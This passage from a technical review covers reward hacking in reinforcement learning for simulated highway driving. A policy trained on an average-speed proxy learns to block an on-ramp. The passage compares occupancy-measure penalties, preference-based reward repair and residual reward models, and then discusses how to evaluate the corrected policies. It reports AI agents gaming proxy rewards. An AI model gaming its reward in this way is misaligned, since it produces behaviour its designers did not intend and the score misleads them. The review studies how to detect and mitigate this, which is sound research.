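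$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\tilde J_{\text{ref}}}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-J_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma}\right]>0$$

Here $\tilde J_{\text{ref}}$ and $J_{\text{ref}}$ are the average rewards over the reference policy's driving, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

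The correlation rules out absurd cases, such as training on the exact opposite of the true reward. That would also produce terrible driving, but nobody would call such a score a proxy. The reference policy sets the threshold because a designer should keep the old policy if the new one is worse.

Correlation is a deliberately weak requirement. In 2022, Skalse and others looked for proxies that training can't exploit at all and found that only multiples of the true reward qualify. Under the newer definition, a proxy can be wrong by any amount in situations the reference policy never reaches. Average speed in the on-ramp task is one such proxy.

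Whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the reference policy. A policy that merges clumsily counts as hacking when compared with a good driver, but as an improvement when compared with a bad one. Only an experimenter can measure $\rho$, because calculating it requires the true reward.

### Keep the policy close to the reference

If reward hacking happens in states that the reference policy rarely reaches, the designer can discourage the trained policy from going there by maximizing the proxy reward minus a penalty for differing from the reference. The usual penalty, which language model developers also use, measures how differently the two policies would act in the same state.

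Like the detectors that compare actions, this penalty can miss small differences that add up. In an invented example, two policies wait at the end of an on-ramp. Each second, the reference policy has a 10% chance of pulling out and the new policy has a 1% chance. These probabilities differ by only nine percentage points, but the reference waits 10 seconds on average and the new policy waits 100. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the policies' *occupancy measures*, which describe how much of its time each policy spends in each state and what it does there. They also prove that, in general, almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee how the true reward will change.

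With the occupancy measure they do get a guarantee. For any policy with average true reward $J$ and average proxy reward $\tilde J$,

$$\frac{J-J_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\tilde J-\tilde J_{\text{ref}}}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's driving has moved away from the reference's. To compute it, take the ratio of the time the policy spends in a situation to the time the reference spends there, subtract 1, and average over the policy's driving.

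The bound comes from splitting the proxy reward into a part that follows the true reward and a part unrelated to it. A policy can exploit the unrelated part only by spending its time differently from the reference policy, and $\chi^2$ limits how much it can gain this way. Any further gain in proxy reward must come from the part that follows the true reward.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy reward by 0.7 standard deviations. The new policy spends 10% of its time in some unusual situation and otherwise drives like the reference. The guarantee then depends on how unusual that situation is:

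| Share of the reference's time | χ² | KL divergence | True reward changes by at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.14 | +0.20 standard deviations |
| 0.1% | 9.8 | 0.37 | −1.47 standard deviations |

If the reference never gets into the situation, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The table also includes the KL divergence, the more common measure of difference. When the situation becomes ten times rarer, $\chi^2$ grows by a factor of 12 and the KL divergence by only 2.5, so a penalty based on $\chi^2$ increases much more sharply for driving that the reference hardly ever does.

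Nobody can compute $\chi^2$ exactly for a realistic road, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the two policies' driving, estimate the ratio from its output, and subtract an amount proportional to that ratio from the reward at every step. In the ramp example, a car standing still where the reference almost never does would receive a large penalty each second. According to the bound, the penalty's weight should be $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, but a designer doesn't know $\rho$. Laidlaw and colleagues try a range of weights and report the best one for each kind of penalty, but identifying the best one again requires the true reward.

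In the on-ramp task, where the reference scores −2.28 thousand and a policy trained on the true reward −0.93, the constrained policies had these median true rewards, in thousands:

| What the penalty compares | χ² | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | −1.29 | −1.33 |
| States | −2.18 | −1.34 |
| States and actions together | −1.15 | −1.25 |

All six penalties stopped the typical run from blocking the ramp. The best closed 84% of the gap between the reference and the policy trained on the true reward, but the simpler penalty on actions closed 73%, so this task is only mild evidence for comparing states. The evidence is stronger in the blood glucose simulator, where the reference scored −72.6 thousand. The best penalty on actions scored −74.8 thousand with χ² and −73.4 thousand with KL, both slightly worse than the reference, while the penalty on states and actions scored −47.6 thousand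 with χ².

Comparing states alone did poorly with $\chi^2$. That may be because the guarantee for comparing states alone holds only if the reward doesn't depend on the action, and the traffic rewards include a term for acceleration, which the policy sets directly. With the KL divergence, the states-only median looks fine, but the standard deviation is 22.6, about what you would get if four runs ended near −1.3 and the fifth blocked the ramp completely.

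A constraint leaves the faulty reward in place, so the strength of the constraint matters a great deal. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a tension in such methods between suppressing hacking and permitting legitimate improvement. For instance, if the reference policy never overtakes, the penalty for departing from it discourages overtaking as well as parking on the ramp.

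### Learn a reward from comparisons

To change the reward itself, an algorithm needs a rule that connects people's answers to numbers. Nearly everyone uses the *Bradley–Terry model*. If two trajectories have returns $G_1$ and $G_2$, it assumes that a person prefers the first with probability

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma(G_1-G_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}}$$

(From here on, $\sigma$ is this S-shaped curve and no longer a standard deviation.) Equal returns give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 5 points gives over 99%.

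In standard reward learning, which Christiano and colleagues made popular in 2017, there is no written reward. A neural network gives every step a number, and the numbers add up to a return for each trajectory. Training adjusts the network to make the observed answers likely, by minimizing

$$-\sum\log P(\text{preferred trajectory}\succ\text{rejected trajectory})$$

This is the cross-entropy loss mentioned earlier. The driving policy then trains on the network's rewards, people compare some of the new drives, and the cycle repeats.

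The network starts with no information about driving, so people have to teach it even that crashes are bad. A single comparison of two long drives gives it little information about which seconds mattered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a toy task in which a robot should water every tomato plant on a grid by visiting each one once. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward function rewarded the robot for entering any square with a tomato, so the robot stayed at one plant. The driving equivalent might be a car that keeps dropping back behind the same truck to overtake it again.

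### Correct the proxy instead of replacing it

A written reward for driving is usually right about most things. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published in October 2025 and revised in January 2026, therefore keeps it and learns only what to add:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $g$ is a neural network, the correction. In the on-ramp task, each round has four steps:

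1. A policy trains on the current reward. It starts from a copy of the reference policy.
2. The program records 19 drives by the new policy and 19 by the reference.
3. The labeler compares every drive of one policy with every drive of the other, which makes 361 comparisons.
4. A fresh correction network trains on all the comparisons so far, and the result goes on top of the original proxy.

Suppose the proxy gives 10 points to a drive that blocks the ramp and 8 to one that merges. The model's probability that a person prefers merging is then $\sigma(8-10)$, or 0.12. The labeler does prefer merging, so the reward needs correcting. If the correction takes 4 points off the blocking drive, the probability rises to $\sigma(8-6)$, or 0.88.

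Adding 4 points to the merging drive would have given the same 0.88, and the standard loss doesn't distinguish between the two. But they lead to different driving. Suppose there is also a smoother way to merge that people would like even better, to which the proxy gives 9 points and which no policy has tried yet:

| | Proxy | Blocking lowered by 4 | Merging raised by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the ramp | 10 | 6 | 10 |
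| Merging like the reference | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Merging more smoothly | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Lowering scores leaves the smoother merge with the highest score, so training will push the next policy toward it, whereas raising scores will lead the next policy to copy the reference.

PBRR builds this preference into its loss with two extra terms. Write $\tau_w$ for the trajectory the labeler preferred, $\tau_l$ for the rejected one, and $g(\tau)$ for the total correction over a trajectory. The loss is

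$$-\sum\log P(\tau_w\succ\tau_l)\;+\;\lambda\,\underset{\text{proxy right}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_w)^2+g(\tau_l)^2\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\underset{\text{proxy wrong}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_w)^2\big]$$

The middle term penalizes any correction to pairs that the original proxy ranked the same way as the labeler. The last term applies to the remaining pairs and penalizes corrections to the preferred trajectory only. In the example, raising the merging drive by 4 adds a penalty of $16\lambda$, while lowering the blocking drive by 4 adds none. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 divided by the number of pairs that the proxy ranked correctly, so both penalties shrink as the number of such pairs grows.

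Lowering scores is the right repair if the proxy's mistakes are mostly overestimates. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think most known examples of reward hacking are of this kind, since designers tend to misjudge how small rewards add up or which loopholes exist. They call a proxy optimistic if it is at least as high as the true reward at every step. This condition means little if taken literally, because a designer could meet it by adding a large constant. In practice, it matters whether the proxy ranks good driving below something bad, as in the example, or rewards good driving so little that the policy never tries it during training.

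The second problem is harder for PBRR. If the proxy gave the smoother merge only 5 points, the repaired reward would rank it below both alternatives. The next policy would merge like the reference, the labeler would see two similar drives, and nobody would find out that a smoother merge exists. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a similar failure. They also construct a case where PBRR needs only one comparison, while choosing pairs at random takes half as many comparisons as there are options. In a version of the tomato task where the proxy penalizes visits to three of the nine plants, PBRR still got close to the best possible result but needed more comparisons.

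A repaired highway reward also has to allow for cars that stop briefly. The correction is calculated one step at a time, with no record of how long a car has been waiting. It can still penalize long waits more than short ones by subtracting a little for every step that a car stands on the ramp. At 0.1 points per step, the penalty is 2 points for a 20-step wait and 30 points for a 300-step wait. This would make the speed reward behave much more like commute time.

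### The on-ramp with a repaired reward

The reference policy in this experiment imitates a handful of drives by the Intelligent Driver Model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare PBRR with five other methods:

| Method | Written reward | Comparisons | Penalty for leaving the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBRR | kept and corrected | new policy against reference | no |
| State-Constrained-PPO | kept as it is | none | yes |
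| Online-RLHF | none | the pairs the reward networks disagree on most | no |
| Online-State-Constraint | none | new policy against reference | yes |
| RRM | kept and corrected | the pairs the reward networks disagree on most | no |
| RRM + State-Constraint | kept and corrected | new policy against reference | yes |

RRM stands for residual reward model, explained below. For the methods with a penalty, the researchers picked the penalty type and weight that gave the best true reward, which gave those baselines some advantage.

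PBRR's final policy drove better than the reference, and no other method did better within the number of comparisons tested. PBRR was also more stable than several of the other methods, whose performance fluctuated or got worse as more answers came in. That instability is a serious drawback for a designer who can't see the true reward and doesn't know when to stop.

In traffic, though, PBRR was no faster than the strongest competing method. After two updates, or 722 comparisons, it only matched Online-RLHF, which had learned its reward from scratch. In the other three tasks, PBRR was well ahead by then. A version of Online-RLHF that deliberately explores situations where its reward is uncertain had matched PBRR in traffic after a single batch.

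Traffic is also the exception in that PBRR's loss seems to matter more there than comparing the new policy against the reference. Given PBRR's loss, the two RRM methods matched its efficiency in traffic but not in the other tasks. With the standard loss, PBRR did worse and was less stable in every task. Either of the two penalties was also enough on its own in traffic.

Even a reference policy with random weights worked. PBRR with such a reference still matched or beat the other methods, which suggests that the comparison drive needs to be different rather than good. (A program did the comparing. A person might find it hard to say which of two hopeless drives is worse.)

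The size of the improvement is hard to judge. The main graphs rescale the true return so that the reference scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1, and they cut off everything below −1. By Laidlaw and colleagues' figures for this task, a policy that blocks the ramp would score about −41, so a complete failure and a moderately bad policy appear at the same height. The appendix shows the unscaled returns, but only as graphs. Each average is over three training runs.

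A program, not a person, compared these drives by computing each one's true return and drawing the answer from the Bradley–Terry model. The model allows for wrong answers, but at a gap of 10 points only about 1 in 22,000 is wrong, and in Laidlaw and colleagues' results the gap between blocking and merging is tens of thousands of points. Unless the program scales the returns down first, the labels for such pairs contain practically no errors.

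The comparisons also take somewhat less work than their number suggests, because they cover only 38 different drives per round. If all 19 reference drives are better than all 19 of the new policy's, all 361 answers are the same, and a person could give them all at once after watching a few recordings. Answering pair by pair at half a minute each would take three hours. Computing time may be the larger burden, since every round trains a new policy on 100 batches of 80,000 steps.

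Some of the tuning would also be hard to repeat on a real road. The researchers chose the learning rate and size of the reward networks using comparisons that included drives by a policy trained on the true reward. A designer who had such drives would have little need to repair the reward. The researchers tuned all the methods that learn from comparisons this way, so it doesn't obviously favour PBRR.

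### Residual reward models

A few months before PBRR, *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) described a method for robots that also adds a learned correction to a written reward. The written reward can be a designer's best guess, a formula from a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. The correction network takes the state, the action and the written reward as inputs.

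Cao and colleagues kept the imitation reward and the correction separate because training one network on demonstrations and then on comparisons worked less well. In a task where a robot arm presses a button, that approach got stuck at a 20% success rate, while a fixed imitation reward plus a correction reached 100%. They attribute the lower rate to the abrupt change of training signal.

Cao and colleagues train the correction with the standard loss, so it can raise the good trajectory's reward instead of lowering the bad one's. They scale the written reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and limit the correction for each step to between −1 and 1. If the written reward puts a bad step more than two standard deviations above a good one, no correction can reverse the order. The limit protects the robot from a few mistaken answers, but it also prevents the correction from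 fixing a badly wrong reward.

In six simulated tasks with numerical input and two with camera images, the method learned from far fewer comparisons than PEBBLE, the standard method it builds on. The labeler in these main experiments was a program that compared short segments using the true reward. The policies also worked on a real robot arm, but none of the tasks involved driving. For the language-model version, the researchers generated five formulas with GPT-5 and kept the one that ran best.

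Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the method did well with robots because the written rewards already led most of the way to the goal. A typical reward increases as the arm gets closer to the object and as the object gets closer to its target. A policy trained on it at least handles the right object, so people can choose between better and worse attempts. On the blocked ramp, the new policy's drives may all be attempts at the wrong thing, and comparing two of them teaches the algorithm which way of blocking the ramp is less bad.

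This explanation fits the tomato task, where the researchers observed it, but it fits the highway task less well, because there the same method matched PBRR once it used PBRR's loss. So someone who already has a residual reward model for a highway policy could try changing the loss before collecting any reference drives.

### What people compare

All of this relies on the Bradley–Terry model with summed rewards, and people may not judge driving that way. For example, a person might compare two ten-second clips. In clip A, every lane is blocked, and the car sensibly follows the traffic at 22 metres per second. In clip B, the road is empty, and the car dawdles at 26 when it could do 30. With a speed reward that runs from 0 at 19 metres per second to 1 at 30, clip A earns 2.7 points and clip B earns 6.4, so the summed-reward model gives a 97% probability that the person prefers B.

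But someone who is judging the driver may well prefer A, because the car in A did the best it could. The *regret* model captures this. The regret of a trajectory is the total amount by which its actions fell short of the best ones available:

$$\text{regret}(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the return from state $s_t$ under perfect driving, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the return if the car takes the action $a_t$ from the clip and then drives perfectly. If we ignore the discount and assume that nothing in either clip affects what happens afterwards, A has a regret of 0 and B has a regret of 3.6. With regret in place of return, the model gives a 97% probability that the person prefers A.

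The mismatch can distort the learned reward. If people prefer A and the algorithm assumes they are comparing summed reward, it has to learn a reward that ranks 22 metres per second above 26. The models also differ when a clip stops just before a crash, because the sum leaves out the crash while the regret includes the action that made it unavoidable.

In 2022 Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and others compared both models with people's answers about short segments, and regret predicted the answers better. The result may not hold for driving, because a person can only judge regret by knowing what the car could have done, and Dandekar and colleagues' crash video experiment suggests that beliefs about a car's abilities are easy to shift. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also say it is unclear whether people would use regret to compare whole drives.

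They couldn't simulate regret in their main tasks because it requires the value of perfect driving in every state, so they had the program compare whole drives by summed reward. Regret and summed reward give the same answer if the two drives start and end in the same state and chance plays no part. On a highway, these conditions hold only roughly. Other cars may arrive at different times, and a drive that blocks the ramp ends with cars still waiting, so the end states differ unless one assumes that nothing after the simulation counts. A person might hold the remaining wait against the policy.

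Whole drives also make learning harder, since each answer covers 300 steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues believe this caused some of the noise in their results. Cao and colleagues chose short segments, which help the algorithm locate the mistake, but their program's answers may be less like a person's.

### What the guarantees assume

PBRR has two kinds of theoretical guarantee, but the traffic experiment doesn't meet the conditions of either. For one, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the policy eventually drives at least as well as the reference. The proof assumes that the labeler judges by regret and never makes a mistake, that the algorithm interprets the answers the same way, that the comparisons cover every drive the two policies could produce, and that training always finds the best policy for the current reward. It also lets the number of rounds go to infinity and requires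 the two extra penalties to vanish in that limit.

In the experiment, the labels follow summed reward, each round covers 38 drives, and training may miss the best policy. The guarantee is also only that the policy will drive at least as well as the reference. If the reference has random weights, a policy that meets this guarantee can still drive badly.

The other guarantee concerns how quickly the algorithm learns. After $T$ rounds, the total shortfall grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. (Confusingly, the same word, "regret", is used for this total as well.) The guarantee assumes that the labeler follows the Bradley–Terry model with summed reward and that the return is a weighted sum of known features of the drive.

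This version also picks drives to compare differently from the one in the experiments. It keeps track of every policy that could still be the best, and it drops the comparison with the reference whenever another pair would be much more informative. That would fix the example where nobody tries the smoother merge. But nobody can list all those policies when the reward is a neural network and there are ten cars to control. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore switched this part off in all their experiments, so the policy finds new ways to merge only if the repaired reward happens to lead to them.

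## Check whether the corrected policy drives as people want

A policy trained on corrections, takeovers or a repaired reward can still drive badly, and the designer can't measure the true reward to find out. Testing therefore has to combine several imperfect checks:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measure crashes, distance, speed and lane changes separately | A gain in one that hides a loss in another | Anything without a measurement, such as cutting in |
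| Repeat with new random seeds and denser traffic | Lucky runs, and habits that need a lot of room | Errors in the simulator itself |
| Train a new policy from scratch on the corrected reward | A correction that only suits the policies it was fitted to | Loopholes that the new policy doesn't find either |
| Get blind judgments from people who gave no feedback | Driving that follows the labelers' instructions but that other people dislike | Rare crashes |

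Jiang and colleagues do the first of these and part of the second.

### Measurements and new traffic

Keeping their four measurements separate is a good start, because a single combined score would let speed make up for crashes. To account for other drivers, a designer could also measure the gap the car leaves when it changes lanes and how hard the car behind then has to brake. The simulator has these numbers even when the policy doesn't receive them.

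The designer can use new seeds to generate fresh traffic, which tests how one particular policy drives, or to repeat training, which tests whether the method reliably produces policies that drive that way. If the designer picks the best of several saved policies, the final test must use traffic that wasn't used to choose it.

Denser traffic is harder for any car, so the test also needs a simple baseline, such as a car that never leaves its lane. If the learned policy's crash rate rises much faster with density than that car's, the policy has probably learned to overtake safely only where gaps are wide.

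### What 50 drives can show

The car that people corrected in Jiang and colleagues' user study crashed in 22% of its drives, compared with 41% for imitation of the same labels. The intervals and distances below are this reference's own calculations from the published figures. For a crash rate $\hat p$ measured over $n$ drives, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

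If each rate came from one set of 50 drives, this gives:

| | ICoPro with human corrections | Imitation of the same corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | 22% | 41% |
| 95% interval | 13% to 35% | 28% to 55% |
| Distance per crash, at most | 6.6 km | 3.4 km |

The intervals overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, and the direct comparison made earlier still slightly favours ICoPro.

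The published rates may also be averages over more than 50 drives. With 250 drives by one policy, the interval for 22% would narrow to 17–28%. But if the 250 drives came from five separately trained policies, differences between the policies would matter more than the number of drives.

A car travelling at 29.02 metres per second covers at most 1,451 metres in 50 seconds, so a hundred such drives cover at most 145 kilometres. With 22 crashes, that is an average of at most 6.6 kilometres per crash. The true distance is shorter because a crash ends the drive early. At the two ends of the interval for the crash rate, the upper limit would be about 4 or 11 kilometres per crash.

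Knox and colleagues' estimates imply that a sober teenager drives about 75,000 kilometres per collision. Showing with 95% confidence that a car does better would take roughly 225,000 kilometres without a crash. That is 155,000 drives of this length, or about 90 days of simulated driving. A computer could run that many, but the result would apply only to simulated traffic.

A policy can therefore match a labeler closely without being safe. The main simulated labeler crashes about once every 12 kilometres, so a perfect copy of it would too. The car trained by people drove at 29 metres per second out of a possible 30, which met the speed goal in the labelers' instructions, but it fell far short of their goal on crashes.

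### Train a new policy on the corrected reward

Some methods, such as ITERS and PBRR, produce a corrected reward that a designer can use to train a new network. Training one is a useful test because the correction was fitted to drives by the policies that trained alongside it. A new policy may try things that none of them did, where the correction is little more than a guess. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran a partial version of this test when they trained for longer on their repaired rewards. A stricter version would start from random weights and use a different training algorithm.

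ICoPro and PVP store what they learn in Q-values and do not produce a corrected reward. The nearest equivalent for them is to repeat the whole procedure, preferably with different labelers.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) provides the reason for switching algorithms. In its survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. Booth and colleagues wanted to know whether a reward tuned this way still works in a different set-up.

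They used a small game in which an agent walks around a grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. A reward for this game is made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

First they trained agents on 5,196 such rewards, ranked the rewards by how well the agents did, and repeated this with a different discount factor or learning rate. The rankings were almost unrelated, with Kendall's tau between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards. Tau was 0.25 for one pair and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five pairs.

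In the most extreme case, an agent trained on one reward spent a total of 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 games with the DDQN algorithm, and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues repeated this comparison with 30 new runs and got totals of about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large and statistically significant, but picking the most extreme case had exaggerated it.

These totals cover all of training, so a reward that agents learn from slowly gets a low score even if the final agent is excellent. The result mostly reflects how quickly agents learn from each reward, and less how well they end up behaving.

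They then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same game. Participants tried about four rewards each, and 53% submitted one whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts. Most of the rewards (83%) worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% also worked when they were in opposite corners. This is a good reason to test a driving reward in heavy traffic too.

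Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants (15 of 22) overfitted their reward to their algorithm or settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if a reward the person had tried and abandoned did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. But they ran this test without the participant's own algorithm and settings, so they would also have counted anyone who simply replaced a good reward with a worse one. Their first experiment gives stronger evidence of overfitting.

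The interviews help explain the faulty rewards. Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, which made standing at the water and drinking forever the best policy. PR1's mild penalty for each slow second on the highway adds up in the same way.

Later work supports this only indirectly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite the study as a reason to automate reward repair, and the practitioners in Muslimani and colleagues' user study also struggled to write good rewards without help. Neither paper tests whether people's hand-tuned rewards fail when the algorithm changes, and nobody seems to have repeated that experiment with a driving task. Driving rewards could plausibly overfit in the same way, but the only direct evidence comes from one small grid.

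### Ask people who gave no feedback

The labelers are poor judges of the corrected policy because they know what they asked for. *ReactDrive* (2026) offers a better example for this step, although its raters judged computer-generated driving videos, not policies. Each of the 34 raters received 20 pairs of videos. They didn't know which system had made which video, and the left and right positions were random. For each pair, they answered four questions, including whether other road users reacted appropriately and which video they preferred overall.

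They completed 623 of the 680 comparisons. That is about 125 for each of the five competing systems, which gives a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points. The real margin is probably wider because one person's 20 answers tend to resemble each other.

Raters could compare the corrected policy with one trained on the proxy reward alone, with both starting from the same highway traffic. The raters shouldn't see the labelers' instructions. It would be better to ask them which car they would rather ride in and which they would rather have behind them.

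It also helps to ask people about safety separately. For *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), real people labeled drives from highway-env's intersection and U-turn tasks. They judged task completion, safety and overall preference in separate rounds, with the drives randomly reshuffled each time to minimize each answer's influence on the next. Those labels were for training, but the same design would suit a test.

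Human ratings can't replace a count of crashes, because short clips rarely show one. A car that travels at 29 metres per second and crashes every 6.6 kilometres will crash about once every 227 seconds, so a ten-second clip has roughly a 4% chance of showing a crash. A rater who watches ten clips has a nearly two in three chance of seeing no crashes, and may well prefer this car to a slower, safer one. The designer could then tell raters the crash rates and ask again. If many of them change their minds, they were judging driving style the first time.

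### What the simulated highway leaves out

A policy that passes all of these checks in highway-env may still not drive as people want on a real road. The other cars in the simulator all follow a formula, so a policy that cuts in closely may depend on the car behind always braking in time.

The policy also makes only one decision per second, so a car at 29 metres per second travels 29 metres between decisions. Jiang and colleagues set a minimum speed, and with that limit no test can show whether the car would stop for a traffic jam.

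Finally, the policy receives the exact positions and speeds of the cars in its table, and its driving can change considerably when such information is less accurate. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) starts training with a perfect overhead view of the scene, then switches to a degraded one to prepare for a real vehicle. With one of the three algorithms tested, the collision rate fell to between 0.31 and 0.48 at the switch because the car became much more cautious and covered far less distance. Judged by collisions alone, the driving would have seemed to improve with the degraded view.

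Real vehicles also respond to steering and braking in ways that are hard to simulate. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this a central reason why policies transfer badly. According to the paper, most research on reinforcement learning for driving is limited to simulation or *open-loop* tests, which compare a planned path with a recording without having the car drive it.

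There seems to be no published test of a highway-env policy on recorded traffic or a real road, with or without human feedback. In studies that use this simulator, "transfer" refers to transfer within simulation. *FAST* (2025) reuses policies from one highway-env task in another, and *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) runs its experiments in a modified version of the simulator.

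The closest highway result comes from a different simulator, GPUDrive. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) trained a policy for 3 billion steps on 22 American highway maps, then tested it without further training on 512 ten-second scenes from exiD, a dataset of real highway traffic. Each scene included at least one lane change. Vehicles started from their recorded positions, and the driving after that was simulated. So a highway policy can be tested on real road layouts it has never seen, but this one involved no human preferences.

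### Human preferences on recorded and real roads

Other researchers have applied human preferences to recordings of real roads, mostly with policies that plan a path a few seconds ahead. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 recorded scenes from the self-driving company Waymo, chosen for being rare and difficult. Some are from freeways, especially those where another car cuts in. Experts rated three possible five-second paths for a scene on a scale of 0 to 10, and a planner gets a high score if its path is close to one they liked.

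This test has a clear advantage over comparing the planner's path with the recorded driver's, because several paths can be acceptable. But it is open-loop, so if a planner drifts slightly towards the next lane, no other car reacts and the error never grows. The score therefore can't show how a whole overtaking manoeuvre would turn out.

In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to drive in particular styles, such as aggressively. The reward increases as the planned path gets closer to the one a human driver took in that style, so the feedback is more like a demonstration than a judgment. They report more aggressive paths and a score of 93.95 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that replays recorded scenes without letting other cars react. That score is based on hand-written rules about progress, comfort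 and time to collision, so it doesn't measure whether anyone prefers the driving.

*DriveCritic* (2025) tests such rules against people's judgments. It collects pairs of paths from NAVSIM scenes where the rules tend to fail, with the preferred path in each pair labeled, and trains a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) to choose between them. The model's choices matched the labels 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper calls the labels expert human preferences, but *DriveJudge* (2026), which reuses the dataset, describes them as written by GPT-4 and verified by humans. If so, the 76% may partly reflect agreement between two models, since people who check a suggested answer are likely to accept it when the choice is close.

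Such labels are becoming more common. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method in which a vision-language model generates all the preference pairs to reduce the need for human labelers. The survey also warns that these methods are limited by how accurately the comparisons reflect what people prefer.

*Drive My Way* (2026) tests whether a policy can adapt to an individual, and reports results for two drivers from the training data and two new ones. The policy's speed, acceleration and following distance differed consistently between the four, and human evaluators could recognize whose habits it was imitating. But four drivers is a very small sample, and recognizing a driver's style doesn't show that people want to be driven that way.

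On real roads, people have mostly given feedback by taking over from the vehicle. Besides the campus experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes a vehicle that learned while a person supervised it. Takeovers were frequent for the first 10,000 steps and then fell. They rose again around step 50,000, when the researchers added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By step 80,000, the vehicle completed its route without help.

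A falling takeover rate is encouraging, but the rate depends on the supervisor as well as the car. Knox and colleagues make this point about miles per disengagement, which California requires companies to report. A safety driver who takes over at the slightest doubt lowers that number while preventing collisions, and a relaxed one does the opposite. Knox and colleagues suggest reading it together with miles per collision, but measuring that for a vehicle on a short campus or test route would take far more driving than anyone has reported.
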